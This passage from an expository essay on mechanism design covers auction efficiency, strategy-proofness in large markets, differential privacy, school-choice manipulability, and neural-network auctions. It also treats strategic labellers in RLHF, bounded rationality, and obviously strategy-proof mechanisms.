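The bound improves if the bidder switches to a random bid $b$ between 0 and $(1-1/e)\,v$, drawn with density $1/(v-b)$. Its expected profit is then at least $(1-1/e)\,v-p$, and the same steps guarantee a fraction $1-1/e$, or about 63 per cent.

The bids in this argument depend only on the bidder's own value, so the bound holds even when values are correlated. In that case, no better bound is possible. With independent values, the guarantee is much stronger. *First Price Auction is $1-1/e^2$ Efficient* (2022) proves that the exact figure is $1-1/e^2$, or about 0.865, so an equilibrium loses at most 13.53 per cent of the maximum possible welfare. Both bounds assume that bidders know their own values and have reached an equilibrium, and neither includes the effort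 bidders spend predicting one another.

A strategy-proof mechanism can do worse on the price of anarchy, because a second-price auction has equilibria in which the bidder with the lower value wins. If the winner values the item at 0.01 and the loser values it at 10, the auction loses 99.9 per cent of the possible welfare. The price of anarchy is therefore as bad as it can be, even though no bidder can gain by misreporting. However, this equilibrium requires the winner to bid far above their value for no benefit.

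### When one participant among many hardly matters

In a large market, one participant may have too little influence to profit from lying. The economists Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish formalized this idea as strategy-proofness in the large. A mechanism meets this standard if the gain from misreporting shrinks to zero as the number of participants grows. The definition assumes that the others' reports are drawn independently from a distribution that gives every possible report some probability.

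In an auction of 50 identical items, 100 bidders each want one item, and each has a value drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$. Under uniform pricing, the 50 highest bidders win and all pay the lowest winning bid. A winner can lower the price only if its own bid sets it, and then only as far as the highest losing bid. With 99 truthful rivals, neighbouring bids are 0.01 apart on average, so even a bidder who could see every other bid would gain at most 0.01 on average by misreporting. With 10,000 bidders and 5,000 items, the average gain is at most 0.0001.

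Under pay-as-bid pricing, each winner pays its own bid. A bidder with value 0.8 gains nothing by bidding truthfully, but if it bids slightly more than 0.5, it almost certainly wins and gains nearly 0.3. That gain stays the same as the market grows.

Governments often sell treasury securities by pay-as-bid auction, and Pycia and Woodward list electricity generation and central-bank asset purchases among the format's other uses. These auctions need not be wasteful even when the gain from misreporting persists. If every bidder with a value above 0.5 bids about 0.5, the same bidders win and pay about the same as under uniform pricing. But they have to predict the cutoff, and a bidder who guesses too low misses an item it should have won.

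Even in a large market, a participant can gain a lot by misreporting if the others' reports happen to leave a large gap. If 49 rivals bid 1 and 50 bid 0, the remaining bidder sets the price, and one with value 0.8 could lower it from 0.8 to almost 0. Azevedo and Budish's standard permits this because such bids become extremely unlikely as the market grows.

The guarantee also fails for a large participant. Suppose a bank wants ten items worth 0.55 each, the uniform price is 0.50 if it buys all ten, and the price falls by 0.01 for each item it gives up. The bank earns 0.50 by buying ten items and 0.56 by buying seven, so it gains by understating its demand. This incentive remains if the bank grows with the market.

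### Limiting influence by adding chance

A designer who can't rely on a large market can limit each participant's influence directly. Differential privacy, which computer scientists developed to protect individuals in published statistics, requires that one person's data have little effect on the probability of any result. McSherry and Talwar, in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, realised that this also weakens the incentive to lie. A mechanism $M$ that uses chance is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if

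$$\Pr[M(\theta_i',\theta_{-i})=x]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(\theta_i,\theta_{-i})=x]$$

for every outcome $x$, every participant $i$, every two reports $\theta_i$ and $\theta_i'$, and all reports by the others.

A participant's expected payoff is the average of its payoffs from the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A lie can multiply each probability by at most $e^\varepsilon$, so if payoffs are never negative, it can multiply the expected payoff by at most $e^\varepsilon$ too. If payoffs are between 0 and 1, the gain from misreporting is therefore at most $e^\varepsilon-1$, or about 0.105 when $\varepsilon=0.1$. *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013) stresses that the $e^\varepsilon$ limit applies to every non-negative payoff function at once, so the designer doesn't need to know what participants want.

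In McSherry and Talwar's method, the probability of choosing an outcome grows exponentially with its score. In the earlier Borda example with four candidates, three voters gave A a total of 7 points, B 6, C 5 and D none. One ballot can change a candidate's score by at most 3 points. To achieve $\varepsilon=0.1$, the designer can choose each candidate with probability proportional to $e^{0.1s/6}$, or $e^{s/60}$, where $s$ is the candidate's score. The table shows the result when equal numbers of voters hold each of the three rankings.

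| Voters | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Chance of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 26% | 25% | 23% |
| 300 | 82% | 15% | 3% | Almost 0 |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

Three voters would do about as well by choosing a winner at random, but 3,000 voters lose almost nothing. The limit on how much a voter can gain by lying is the same in each row. It applies to one voter lying alone and weakens quickly for groups who lie together.

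The inequality behind this guarantee works in both directions, so a participant also loses at most about 0.105 by lying. Someone who values keeping their opinion secret at more than that, or who finds it tiresome to form an opinion, may do better to submit nonsense. In such cases, approximate truthfulness gives the designer no reason to expect honest reports.

Designers can restore a strict incentive to report truthfully by running, with small probability, a second mechanism that punishes lies regardless of how good the outcome is. However, if the second mechanism's outcome visibly depends on individual reports, using it can sacrifice the privacy that made the first mechanism attractive.

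### Ranking school-choice rules that students can manipulate

School districts have often replaced one manipulable rule with another. In autumn 2009, about 14,000 children applied for 3,040 places at Chicago's nine selective high schools. After collecting the applicants' rankings, officials noticed that the system was rejecting high-scoring children because of the order in which those children had listed schools. They abandoned the rule and asked everyone to submit a new list.

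The old rule was a version of the Boston mechanism that considered only four choices, so a child who ranked a competitive school first could miss out on a place at her second choice. Under the new rule, the child with the highest score receives her favourite school, the next child receives her favourite among those with places left, and so on. This is strategy-proof if children can list every school, but Chicago still allowed only four. A child whose four favourites were likely to fill up before her turn would do better to replace one of them with a safer choice. In its letter, the district told families to rank honestly but also to identify schools where they had "a reasonable chance of acceptance".

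*School Admissions Reform in Chicago and England* (Pathak and Sönmez, 2013) compares such rules by the combinations of students' true preferences under which someone could gain by lying. Rule X is more manipulable than rule Y if, whenever some student could gain by lying under Y, some student could also gain by lying under X, and the reverse is not always true. The paper proves that Chicago's old rule was more manipulable than the new one. When students have complete rankings of the schools, the old rule was also at least as manipulable as any rule under which nobody loses a place at her first-choice school to a lower-scoring child. Chicago raised the limit to six choices in 2010, and the paper shows that longer lists make this kind of rule less manipulable.

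England made a similar change by law. Its 2007 School Admissions Code barred more than 150 local authorities from using "first preference first" systems, in which a school favours children who ranked it higher. Many authorities moved to deferred acceptance with short lists, which children can still manipulate. As far as Pathak and Sönmez knew, no economists had guided either reform. Seattle adopted a strategy-proof rule in 1999, apparently without explaining it well to families, but returned to the Boston mechanism in 2009.

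The ranking is cautious, because it requires one rule's vulnerable situations to include all of the other's. But it doesn't account for how many students can gain in each situation, or by how much. Bonkoungou and Nesterov (2020), in *Comparing School Choice and College Admission Mechanisms*, argue that this matters in Chicago. Suppose every child prefers each of five elite schools to all the others. Children who rank schools truthfully then list only elite schools, so places elsewhere stay empty and some unassigned child could gain by listing a school with empty places. This happens under both the old rule and the 2009 rule, whatever the children's preferences within each tier, so the two rules cannot be distinguished by the ranking.

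Bonkoungou and Nesterov instead ask which schools a student could enter through a lie that benefits the student. In their simplified version of Chicago's school system, each school has 400 places.

| Rule | Students who could not get into an elite school through a profitable lie |
|---|---|
| Boston mechanism, four choices | The top 400 |
| Assignment in order of score, four choices | The top 1,600 |
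| Assignment in order of score, six choices | Everyone |

With six choices, the 2,000 highest-scoring children can list all five elite schools and fill them, so no other child can get into one by lying. Lower-scoring children may still gain a place at another school by lying. Bonkoungou and Nesterov also say that Pathak and Sönmez's ranking only partly explains the English reforms, because schools that rewarded first preferences often operated alongside schools that didn't. By their own measure, switching to deferred acceptance with lists of the same length was always an improvement.

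### Auctions that a computer has learned

Myerson's formula gives the best auction for one item when bidders' values are independent. For several items, or for correlated values, researchers sometimes train neural networks to find good rules. RegretNet, which Paul Dütting and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses one network to decide who wins and another to set payments. Training aims to raise the seller's revenue and penalises any gain bidders could make by misreporting.

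Computing that penalty requires searching for profitable lies, and the result is only a lower bound on the misreporting gain because the search may miss the best lie. In the first-price example, a search that tried only bids of 0.1 and 0.7 would find a gain of 0.07, less than half of the true 0.16. An auction that passes the test may therefore still have a weakness that bidders will find later.

An upper bound on the gain must also cover the lies that the search did not test. Suppose the search tests every multiple of 0.1 from 0 to 0.8 and finds a maximum gain of 0.16. Every bid in that range is within 0.05 of a tested one, and the gain $(0.8-b)\,b$ never changes faster than 0.8 per unit of $b$. Untested bids in the range can therefore add at most $0.05\times0.8=0.04$. Bids above 0.8 can only lose money, so the true maximum lies between 0.16 and 0.20.

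For some networks, a solver can do this exactly. In a network of rectified linear units, each unit either outputs zero or passes on its input unchanged. Once the solver fixes which units are active, the whole network is a linear function, and the solver can search over patterns of active units with mixed-integer programming, a method for optimising over yes-or-no choices and continuous quantities together. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) applies such methods to RegretNet with a tolerated regret of 0.0001, and all the RegretNet auctions it reports passed. Verification took between 21 and 100 minutes on a set of ten auctions, even though each of the two networks had only two intermediate layers of 50 units. The number of possible patterns can double with each extra unit, so verification time is a serious obstacle for larger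 networks.

*Search and Verification for Strategyproof Facility Location on Metric Graphs* (2026) seeks proof that participants gain exactly nothing by misreporting. The problem is where to place a facility, such as a library, on a road network when each participant reports a location and wants the facility nearby. A language model helps search for rules and proofs, and a separate checker verifies them with exact arithmetic, so faulty proposals are rejected. For a circular road divided into four edges, one proof certificate covers 64 combinations of edges, split into 23,400 pieces. Other certificates establish limits on how well any strategy-proof rule could perform. The researchers allowed up to 12 hours for each attempt to verify a rule and capped the size of the other certificates, which affected the bounds they could report.

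### How far one labeller can move an AI model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train language models. People compare pairs of outputs, and the developer estimates a reward function from their choices, then trains the model to produce outputs with high estimated reward. Labellers who disagree about how the model should behave are much like voters, and they can try to influence the result by misreporting their preferences. According to Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues, standard RLHF implicitly combines labellers' preferences by the Borda count, a voting rule that rewards such misreporting.

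*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) represents each response by a list of features and each labeller by a weight on every feature. A labeller's payoff from a response is found by multiplying each feature by the labeller's weight on it and adding the results. In the paper's first example, the developer wants to maximise the labellers' total payoff and the model has two possible responses. Response A has features $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and response B has $(\tfrac34,0)$. Labeller 1 cares only about the first feature and labeller 2 only about the second.

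| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| True payoff of labeller 1, weights (1, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| True payoff of labeller 2, weights (0, 1) | 1/2 | 0 |
| True total | **1** | 3/4 |
| Total if labeller 1 claims weights (1, −1) | 1/2 | **3/4** |

Labeller 1 can pretend to dislike the second feature and get response B, which gains labeller 1 a payoff of 1/4 and loses labeller 2 a payoff of 1/2. Maximising the payoff of the worst-off labeller doesn't prevent this kind of manipulation. If labeller 2's true weights are $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, the same lie switches the model from A to B under that rule too, and labeller 1 again gains 1/4.

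A labeller doesn't report weights directly but can choose as if their weights were different. In the choice model these proofs use, someone who values one output 1 unit more than another picks it 73 per cent of the time, and someone who values it 4 units more picks it 98 per cent of the time. A labeller can therefore exaggerate a preference just by choosing more consistently than they otherwise would.

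Misreporting can harm the group far more than it benefits the participant who does it. Suppose 101 labellers are choosing between responses A and B, and each can report preference weights that total up to 1. A hundred of them care only about the first feature, with a weight of 0.01 each, and A has almost 1 unit of it. The last labeller cares only about the second feature, with a weight of 1, and B has 0.01 units of it. B also has almost 1 unit of a third feature that nobody cares about. If the last labeller claims to care only about the third feature, with a weight of 1, B can narrowly win. The last labeller then gains 0.01, while the total payoff falls from almost 1 to 0.01.

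Kleine Buening and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that one strategic labeller can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad. This worst case depends on the honest labellers having weak preferences. If each of the hundred had a weight of 1, the liar's claim would not change the result.

Removing every incentive to misreport can also greatly reduce the total payoff. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a strategy-proof RLHF method with $k$ labellers achieves no more than $1/k$ of the best possible total. The proof treats each possible output as a candidate in an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, along with Gibbard's extension to rules that use chance. Suppose each of ten labellers has a different favourite output worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, while a compromise is worth almost 1 to everyone. The compromise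 gives a total of almost 10, while a rule that follows one labeller, even one chosen at random, gives about 1.

As with tax rates, using the median can limit the effect of misreporting if the choices have the right structure. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's average behaviour independently. Suppose one feature is formality, which can range from −1 to 1, and three labellers give it weights of −1, 0.5 and 3. If the developer adds the weights, the total is positive and the model becomes as formal as possible, but the first labeller can reverse this by claiming a weight of −4. If the developer uses the median, 0.5, the first labeller can't make it negative, whatever weight they claim.

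The developer has to estimate the weights from a limited number of comparisons, so an error might change the sign of a median and create a small reason to lie. The proposed method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, calculates a range of plausible weights for each labeller and chooses the model with the best worst-case result over the medians those ranges allow. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per labeller, the misreporting gain is at most of the order of

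$$\kappa_i\sqrt{d/n},$$

where $\kappa_i$ is smaller when labeller $i$'s comparisons cover the model's possible behaviour more fully. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound if the coverage stays the same. The comparisons have to cover every way the model might behave, including bad ones, because a liar could be trying to bring those about.

Using the median can also lower welfare. The bound on lost welfare has one part of order $\sqrt{d/k}$, which falls as labellers join, and another of order $k\sqrt{d/n}$, which rises. If the number of labellers doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing, so the total number of comparisons rises eightfold. The first part also assumes that the median weight approaches the mean as the group grows, which may not happen if opinions are lopsided. If six labellers in every ten give formality a weight of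 −0.1 and the other four give it a weight of 1, the median makes the model informal. Even though everyone has been honest, the total payoff for every ten labellers is then −3.4, compared with 3.4 for a formal model.

Other researchers pay labellers for honesty, often by adapting VCG, or give more weight over time to those who prove accurate. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many applications. However, payments can also discourage carelessness by labellers who have no interest in the model's behaviour and want to save time. Suppose careful work costs a labeller 1 per question and raises the chance of a correct answer from 50 to 80 per cent. If the developer already knows the answers to 5 per cent of the questions and pays a bonus for each of these the labeller gets right, the bonus must be at least $1/(0.05\times0.3)$, or about 67, to make care worthwhile.

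A buyer of whole datasets can check their quality statistically instead. *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (2026) studies auctions in which sellers may misreport both their costs and the quality of their data, and the buyer's checks are noisy. There is an equilibrium in which sellers whose types are not too extreme report almost truthfully. Under standard assumptions about the noise, the buyer's extra loss from imperfect checking shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\log N/N}$ as the amount of data $N$ grows. Going from 100 data points to 10,000 reduces that expression by a factor of about seven. These checks need a standard of quality that is independent of the reports, and a developer often lacks one when asking labellers what they would prefer a model to do.

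## Do participants reason as well as the theory assumes?

Removing any gain from misreporting produces honest reports only if participants can tell that there is nothing to gain. Li (2024), in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, explains that early theorists had little reason to worry about this because they treated mechanisms as abstract models of everyday trade, and people can haggle well without recognising the model. In the 1990s, economists began to write the actual rules of spectrum auctions and hospital matching, so it started to matter whether participants understood them. Many people, such as families choosing a school, use the rules only once, so they cannot learn from experience.

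Standard predictions credit participants with four abilities:

- They correctly expect how the others will play.
- They have consistent preferences, so removing an option they wouldn't choose never changes what they do choose.
- They can work out what each possible report would lead to for every combination of reports by the others.
- They can do any amount of calculation at no cost.

A strategy-proof mechanism makes correct expectations unnecessary but still relies on the other three abilities.

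In *The human side of mechanism design*, McFadden (2009) describes people as "untrained statisticians" with limited attention, distorted memory and a habit of imitating one another. Details that would not affect a perfect reasoner, such as the wording of a question or the default answer, can therefore change the outcome.

One of McFadden's examples is tax enforcement. Suppose a taxpayer hides \$100 of tax, and the authority audits a fraction $p$ of taxpayers. If it catches the taxpayer, it collects the \$100 plus a penalty of $\gamma$ times the tax. Cheating then saves \$100 with probability $1-p$ and costs an extra $100\gamma$ dollars with probability $p$, so it loses money on average if $\gamma > (1-p)/p$. The penalty must exceed 9 times the tax if the authority audits 10 per cent of taxpayers, and 99 times if it audits 1 per cent. Audits are expensive, so in theory the best policy is very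 rare audits with enormous penalties. But people misjudge very small probabilities, and McFadden concludes that an authority cannot safely make audits too rare.

### How often people misreport when honesty is best

Outside a laboratory, researchers do not know what an item is worth to a bidder. John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin avoided this problem in 1987 by telling each participant what a virtual prize was worth to them and paying the winner that value minus the price. Some participants played 30 second-price auctions with sealed bids, and others played 30 ascending auctions, in which the price rises until only one bidder remains. Choosing when to quit an ascending auction is equivalent to choosing a sealed bid, so in theory the price in both formats should equal the second-highest value. According to Li, this happened in 76 per cent of the ascending auctions but in no more than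 20 per cent of the sealed-bid auctions. Sealed bidders tended to bid too much, and 30 rounds of practice did not correct this. Kagel and Levin found similar behaviour in sealed-bid auctions in 1993.

Overbidding in second-price auctions may persist because it seldom hurts the bidder. Suppose a bidder values an item at 10 and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20. An honest bid earns 2.5 on average. A bid of 12 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between 10 and 12. This happens a tenth of the time, and the bidder then loses 1 on average, so average earnings fall only to 2.4.

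McFadden is more optimistic about second-price auctions and cites several studies in which bidders tended to bid their values. He thinks people respond well when a setting is plainly competitive, the incentives are transparent and mistakes have strong, obvious penalties. However, several later experiments confirmed the gap that Kagel and colleagues found between the two formats. McFadden himself reports that small groups without training often misreported under VCG-style payments in decisions about public projects, though honesty rose sharply once participants had training and detailed information about payoffs.

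People also misreport when the stakes are high. A national clearinghouse uses a version of deferred acceptance to match graduates of American medical schools to their first jobs, and it advises applicants to rank jobs in order of preference. The algorithm accommodates couples, so it is not perfectly strategy-proof, but simulations suggest that only about 1 applicant in 10,000 could gain by misreporting. Alex Rees-Jones nevertheless found that 17 per cent of the applicants he surveyed said they had not ranked jobs truthfully. Such answers may be unreliable, so he and Samuel Skowronek also ran an experiment with monetary rewards, in which medical students who had just been through the match used the same algorithm. Of these students, 23 per cent misreported.

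Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer found misreporting in Israel that is visible without a survey. Applicants for graduate degrees in psychology could rank the same programme twice, once with a scholarship and once without. Some ranked the version without a scholarship higher, although the scholarship was worth thousands of euros and the organisers had given a public lecture showing that the mechanism was strategy-proof. Researchers found the same behaviour among applicants to undergraduate degrees in Hungary. *The Mechanism Is Truthful, Why Aren't You?* (2017) reviews evidence from several countries and finds more misreporting among people with lower cognitive ability and people who expect stronger competition.

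The link with expected competition suggests that some of these choices may not be errors of reasoning. An applicant who thinks she has no chance of a scholarship believes it doesn't matter where she ranks it. Some economists also point to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. An applicant may start to count on a scholarship if she ranks it first, so she may rank an unlikely one lower to avoid disappointment. Under this explanation, she understands the rules but also wants to avoid disappointment, which the model leaves out.

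### When truthful mechanisms are no longer enough

The revelation principle lets a designer consider only truthful direct mechanisms. A direct mechanism drops every message that no type sends in equilibrium, and the proof assumes that people have consistent preferences, so removing these unused options does not change their choices.

Suppose an employer offers a basic, a standard and a premium insurance plan. Cautious employees choose the standard plan because it is in the middle, and bold ones choose the basic plan, which is the result the employer wants. In the direct version, employees report whether they are cautious or bold and get the corresponding plan, so in effect they choose between basic and standard. Without the premium plan, which nobody chose, the standard plan is no longer the middle option, so a cautious employee may prefer the basic plan and claim to be bold.

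Barlo and Dalkıran (2022), in *Behavioral Implementation under Incomplete Information*, credit Rene Saran with first documenting such failures in 2011. They also prove that the revelation principle still holds if choices satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. This condition, which the cautious employees violate, requires that an option someone chooses from a set is also their choice from any subset that contains it.

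Inconsistent choices can also help a designer. Geoffroy de Clippel studied people who share a long-term goal but can resist only a limited number of temptations. Suppose two flatmates want to eat salad, and each can resist one dessert but not two. Offered salad, cake and ice cream, either would choose a dessert. Now suppose each has a switch. They get salad if the switches match, cake if only the first is on, and ice cream if only the second is on. Whatever one flatmate does, the other chooses between salad and a single dessert, so they always get salad. Hayashi, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral strong implementation*, show that schemes of this kind fail when people can coordinate. By acting together, the flatmates could choose any of the three outcomes, and neither can resist two desserts.

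The proof of the revelation principle also has the designer calculate each participant's equilibrium message, which assumes that participants could have found those messages themselves. Conitzer and Sandholm (2004) argue in *Computational criticisms of the revelation principle* that if participants can't find the best lie, a designer may do better with rules under which a perfect reasoner would lie.

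In *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, Rubinstein (2021) retells a story from his work with Jacob Glazer. The director of a business school wants to admit only candidates with transitive preferences: if they prefer $a$ to $b$ and $b$ to $c$, they also prefer $a$ to $c$. A questionnaire asks each candidate to compare $a$ with $b$, $b$ with $c$, and $a$ with $c$. The law requires the director to publish the conditions for admission, and every candidate wants to get in.

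Rubinstein assumes that candidates lie by a simple procedure. They first check whether their honest answers meet all the conditions. If those answers violate a condition of the form "if you say this, you must also say that", they change only the answer in the "that" part. If the new answers meet all the conditions, they submit them. Otherwise they return to their honest answers and try the next condition those answers violate. If nothing works, they answer honestly.

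The director first admits everyone whose answers are transitive. This fails completely, because someone who prefers $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$ simply reverses the last answer. The director then adds two odd conditions:

- If you prefer $a$ to both $b$ and $c$, you must prefer $c$ to $b$.
- If you prefer $c$ to both $a$ and $b$, you must prefer $a$ to $b$.

| True preferences | What the candidate does | Result |
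|---|---|---|
| Four of the six transitive rankings | Answers honestly | Admitted |
| $a$, then $b$, then $c$ | Claims to prefer $c$ to $b$ | Admitted |
| $c$, then $b$, then $a$ | Claims to prefer $a$ to $b$ | Admitted |
| Either of the two cycles | Reverses the answer on $a$ and $c$, which violates one of the new conditions, and gives up | Rejected |

This separates the candidates perfectly, but two groups of good candidates have to lie. No set of conditions of this form could work if every good candidate answered honestly. The director would then have to accept all six transitive rankings, and reversing any one answer in a cycle produces a transitive ranking. A bad candidate would therefore get in by changing one answer to satisfy the first condition that their honest answers violated.

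Perfect reasoners would defeat the questionnaire, since anyone can submit the ranking $a$, $c$, $b$. One candidate could also defeat it by telling the others what to write. Rubinstein doesn't claim that most people follow this exact procedure, but his experiments with Glazer suggest that many people start from the truth when they invent a lie and change the answer that a violated condition points to. Voting and matching systems raise the larger question of whether designers can rely on manipulations being hard to find.

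Limited computation also weakens one of the main attractions of strategy-proof rules, that participants need not think about their rivals. Larson and Sandholm, in *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation*, study participants who must work to discover their own preferences. Suppose a bidder in a second-price auction knows that an item is worth either 0 or 10 to it, with equal probability, and can find out which at a cost of 1. If the highest rival bid is 5, investigating is worthwhile, because it brings an average gain of 2.5, or 1.5 after the cost. If the highest rival bid is 9, the average gain is only 0.5, which is less than the cost. The bidder therefore has to guess what its rivals will bid before deciding whether to investigate.

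### When participants misjudge one another

Wrong beliefs about other people can also raise or lower what a mechanism achieves, but much of the standard theory still holds when participants have such beliefs. In a level-$k$ model, level-0 participants follow some simple rule, level-1 participants choose the best reply to level 0, level-2 participants choose the best reply to level 1, and so on. Participants above level 0 have consistent preferences and calculate without error, but they may be wrong about how many steps ahead the others think.

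Take the trading procedure in which a buyer and a seller each name a price and trade at the average if the buyer's is higher. The seller's cost $c$ and the buyer's value $v$ are both uniform on $[0,1]$. Suppose level-0 traders name their true cost or value. A level-1 seller asking for $s$ then expects a trade with probability $1-s$. If it asks for slightly more, it gains half the increase on each of those trades but loses trades that would have earned it $s-c$. The two effects balance when

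$$s-c=\tfrac12(1-s),\qquad\text{or}\qquad s=\tfrac23c+\tfrac13.$$

By the same reasoning, a level-1 buyer offers $\frac23v$. A level-2 seller expects such offers, which never exceed 2/3, and asks for $\frac23c+\frac29$. A level-2 buyer offers $\frac23v+\frac19$. At the extremes, where these formulas would lead to a loss, we assume that traders name their true cost or value instead.

| Seller | Buyer | They trade if $v-c$ is at least | Average gain from trade |
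|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Level 1 | 1/2 | 0.083 |
| Level 2 | Level 1 | 1/3 | 0.123 |
| Level 1 | Level 2 | 1/3 | 0.123 |
| Level 2 | Level 2 | About 1/6 | 0.153 |

Two level-2 traders gain more than 0.141, the most any equilibrium can achieve without a subsidy. Each expects a tougher opponent than it meets, so it makes a more generous offer. A designer who knew that everyone reasoned at level 2 could take advantage of this.

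A designer who doesn't know people's levels is much more constrained. *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations* (Rubbini, 2023) reports that de Clippel, Saran and Serrano proved in 2019 that if a mechanism must always produce the intended outcome for each combination of types, the outcome rule has to be Bayesian incentive compatible even with level-$k$ participants. The table shows why. When a level-2 seller meets a level-1 buyer, the seller's beliefs are correct, so the seller can't gain by acting as one with a different cost would. If this pair has to reach the same outcomes as every other pair, the intended rule gives sellers no reason to misreport. The same argument applies to buyers when a level-2 buyer meets a level-1 seller. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem then applies, so efficient trade without a subsidy is again impossible.

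Rubbini generalises the argument to many other models of belief. His condition is that, for each type of each participant, there is at least one possible way of playing the mechanism in which that type wouldn't gain by acting as another type does. If this condition holds and every possible way of playing produces the intended rule, the rule must be Bayesian incentive compatible. He proves that the condition is also necessary for this conclusion. The result extends revenue equivalence and the impossibility of efficient trade to people who have never learned to predict each other.

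Some mistaken beliefs do not meet Rubbini's condition. In cursed equilibrium, people underestimate how closely others' actions depend on their private information, so they may not notice that they could gain by acting as a different type. A designer may then be able to implement rules that are not Bayesian incentive compatible. Incentive compatibility also becomes less restrictive if the designer would accept any of several outcome rules. Each type may then expect a different rule, so no single rule has to give every type a reason to be truthful.

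### Making the best choice obvious

The more practical response to limited reasoning is to choose rules that require less of it. In a second-price auction, a bidder has to compare bids case by case. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, looked for rules that make this unnecessary. Truthful play is obviously dominant if, for every deviation, the worst result of truthful play is at least as good as the best result of the deviation, both judged from the earliest point at which the two call for different actions. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if truthful play is obviously dominant for every type of every participant.

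An ascending auction passes this test and a sealed-bid auction fails it, as a bidder with a value of 10 can see.

| Decision | Worst result of truthful play | Best result of deviating |
|---|---|---|
| Price has reached 6: stay in (truthful) or quit | 0 | 0 |
| Price has reached 11: quit (truthful) or stay in | 0 | 0 |
| Sealed bid: 10 (truthful) or 11 | 0 | Almost 10 |

Whenever a sealed bid of 11 wins the item at a low price, a bid of 10 would have won at the same price. But a bidder has to compare the two bids case by case to see this. Someone who considers only the possible results of each bid sees that 11 might win for almost nothing and that 10 might lose. Li proves that obviously dominant strategies are exactly those that someone can recognise as dominant without comparing case by case, knowing only which results might follow each action.

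Obvious strategy-proofness also reduces the need to trust the designer. A seller who has seen the sealed bids could add a fake one just below the winner's. In an ascending auction, the seller could still invent rivals to push the price up, but a bidder would still do best to stay in until the price reached their value. The US Federal Communications Commission used this property when it bought back broadcasting rights from television stations in an auction completed in 2017. It offered each station a falling price, which the station could accept or quit and stay on the air. The offers relied on algorithms that checked interference among up to 3,000 stations, and most stations could not verify these checks. Li points out that they didn't need to, because continuing until the price fell below the value of staying on the air was obviously the best strategy.

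Li tested the idea in a 2015 experiment with 144 students at Ohio State University, in 36 groups of four. Half of the groups played ten second-price auctions, and half played ten ascending auctions in which they could see how many bidders remained. Each group then played ten rounds of an unfamiliar variant in which the winner had to beat the second-highest bid by a random amount of up to \$3, and paid the second-highest bid plus that amount.

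In the last part, the students received prizes worth between nothing and \$1.25. In some groups, each student submitted a ranked list, and a computer gave each in turn the highest-ranked prize on their list that was still available. In other groups, the students took turns picking a prize. Both procedures are strategy-proof, but only picking in turn is obviously strategy-proof. The list procedure isn't, because a student who swaps their top two prizes may get the second-best prize, while one who ranks them honestly may get the third-best.

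| Measure of error | Rounds | Strategy-proof only | Obviously strategy-proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard auction: average error in price | 1–5 | \$8.04 | \$3.19 |
| | 6–10 | \$4.99 | \$1.77 |
| Unfamiliar auction: average error in price | 1–5 | \$3.99 | \$1.83 |
| | 6–10 | \$3.69 | \$1.29 |
| Prizes: share of games with a wrong outcome | 1–5 | 43.3% | 7.8% |
| | 6–10 | 28.9% | 6.7% |

The error in price is the gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value. If everyone had bid truthfully in the standard auctions, the winner would have earned about \$4 on average, so an average error of \$8 is very large. When participants ranked prizes, 29 per cent of the lists contained mistakes, although the best strategy was just to put four sums of money in order. Language-model agents also do better in some auction formats than others, and *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level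 Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) finds that the formats rank in the same order for them as for people.

### What obvious strategy-proofness rules out

When selling one item to the bidder who values it most, the designer loses nothing by requiring an obvious best choice. In other settings, this requirement can rule out an attractive procedure. One example is top trading cycles, a way for people who each own one good to exchange goods without money. Everybody points to the owner of their favourite good. Whenever the pointing forms a closed loop, the people in the loop trade and leave, and the rest point again. Top trading cycles is strategy-proof, but Li shows that with three or more people, no obviously strategy-proof procedure can produce the same results.

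Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat each prefer both of the others' goods to their own. One of them has to be first to reveal which of the two they like better. Say it is Ann, who likes Ben's good best and Cat's second best. If she tells the truth, Ben and Cat may turn out to want each other's goods, leaving Ann with her own. If she says she likes Cat's good best, Cat may want Ann's, and Ann gets her second choice. So the worst she can get by telling the truth is worse than the best she can get by lying. The same is true if Ben or Cat goes first, so changing the order doesn't avoid the problem.

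Similarly, for some school priorities, no obviously strategy-proof procedure can produce the results of deferred acceptance. *On the approximation guarantee of obviously strategyproof mechanisms* (2018) notes that a well-known family of obviously strategy-proof auctions performs quite poorly on several allocation problems compared with what ordinary strategy-proof rules can achieve. *Impossibilities for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2023) examines how close obviously strategy-proof auctions can come to the best allocation when bidders want combinations of items.

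The criterion also includes some games that are hard to play. If White can force a win from some position in chess, the winning strategy is obviously dominant, because its worst result is a win and no deviation can do better. But finding that strategy may require planning more moves ahead than any human can. Marek Pycia and Peter Troyan therefore proposed stricter criteria that limit how far ahead a participant has to plan. An ascending auction meets one that requires looking only one step ahead. At a price of 6, a bidder who values the item at 10 can plan to stay in now and quit at the next price, see that this can't lose money, and make the same plan again at 7.

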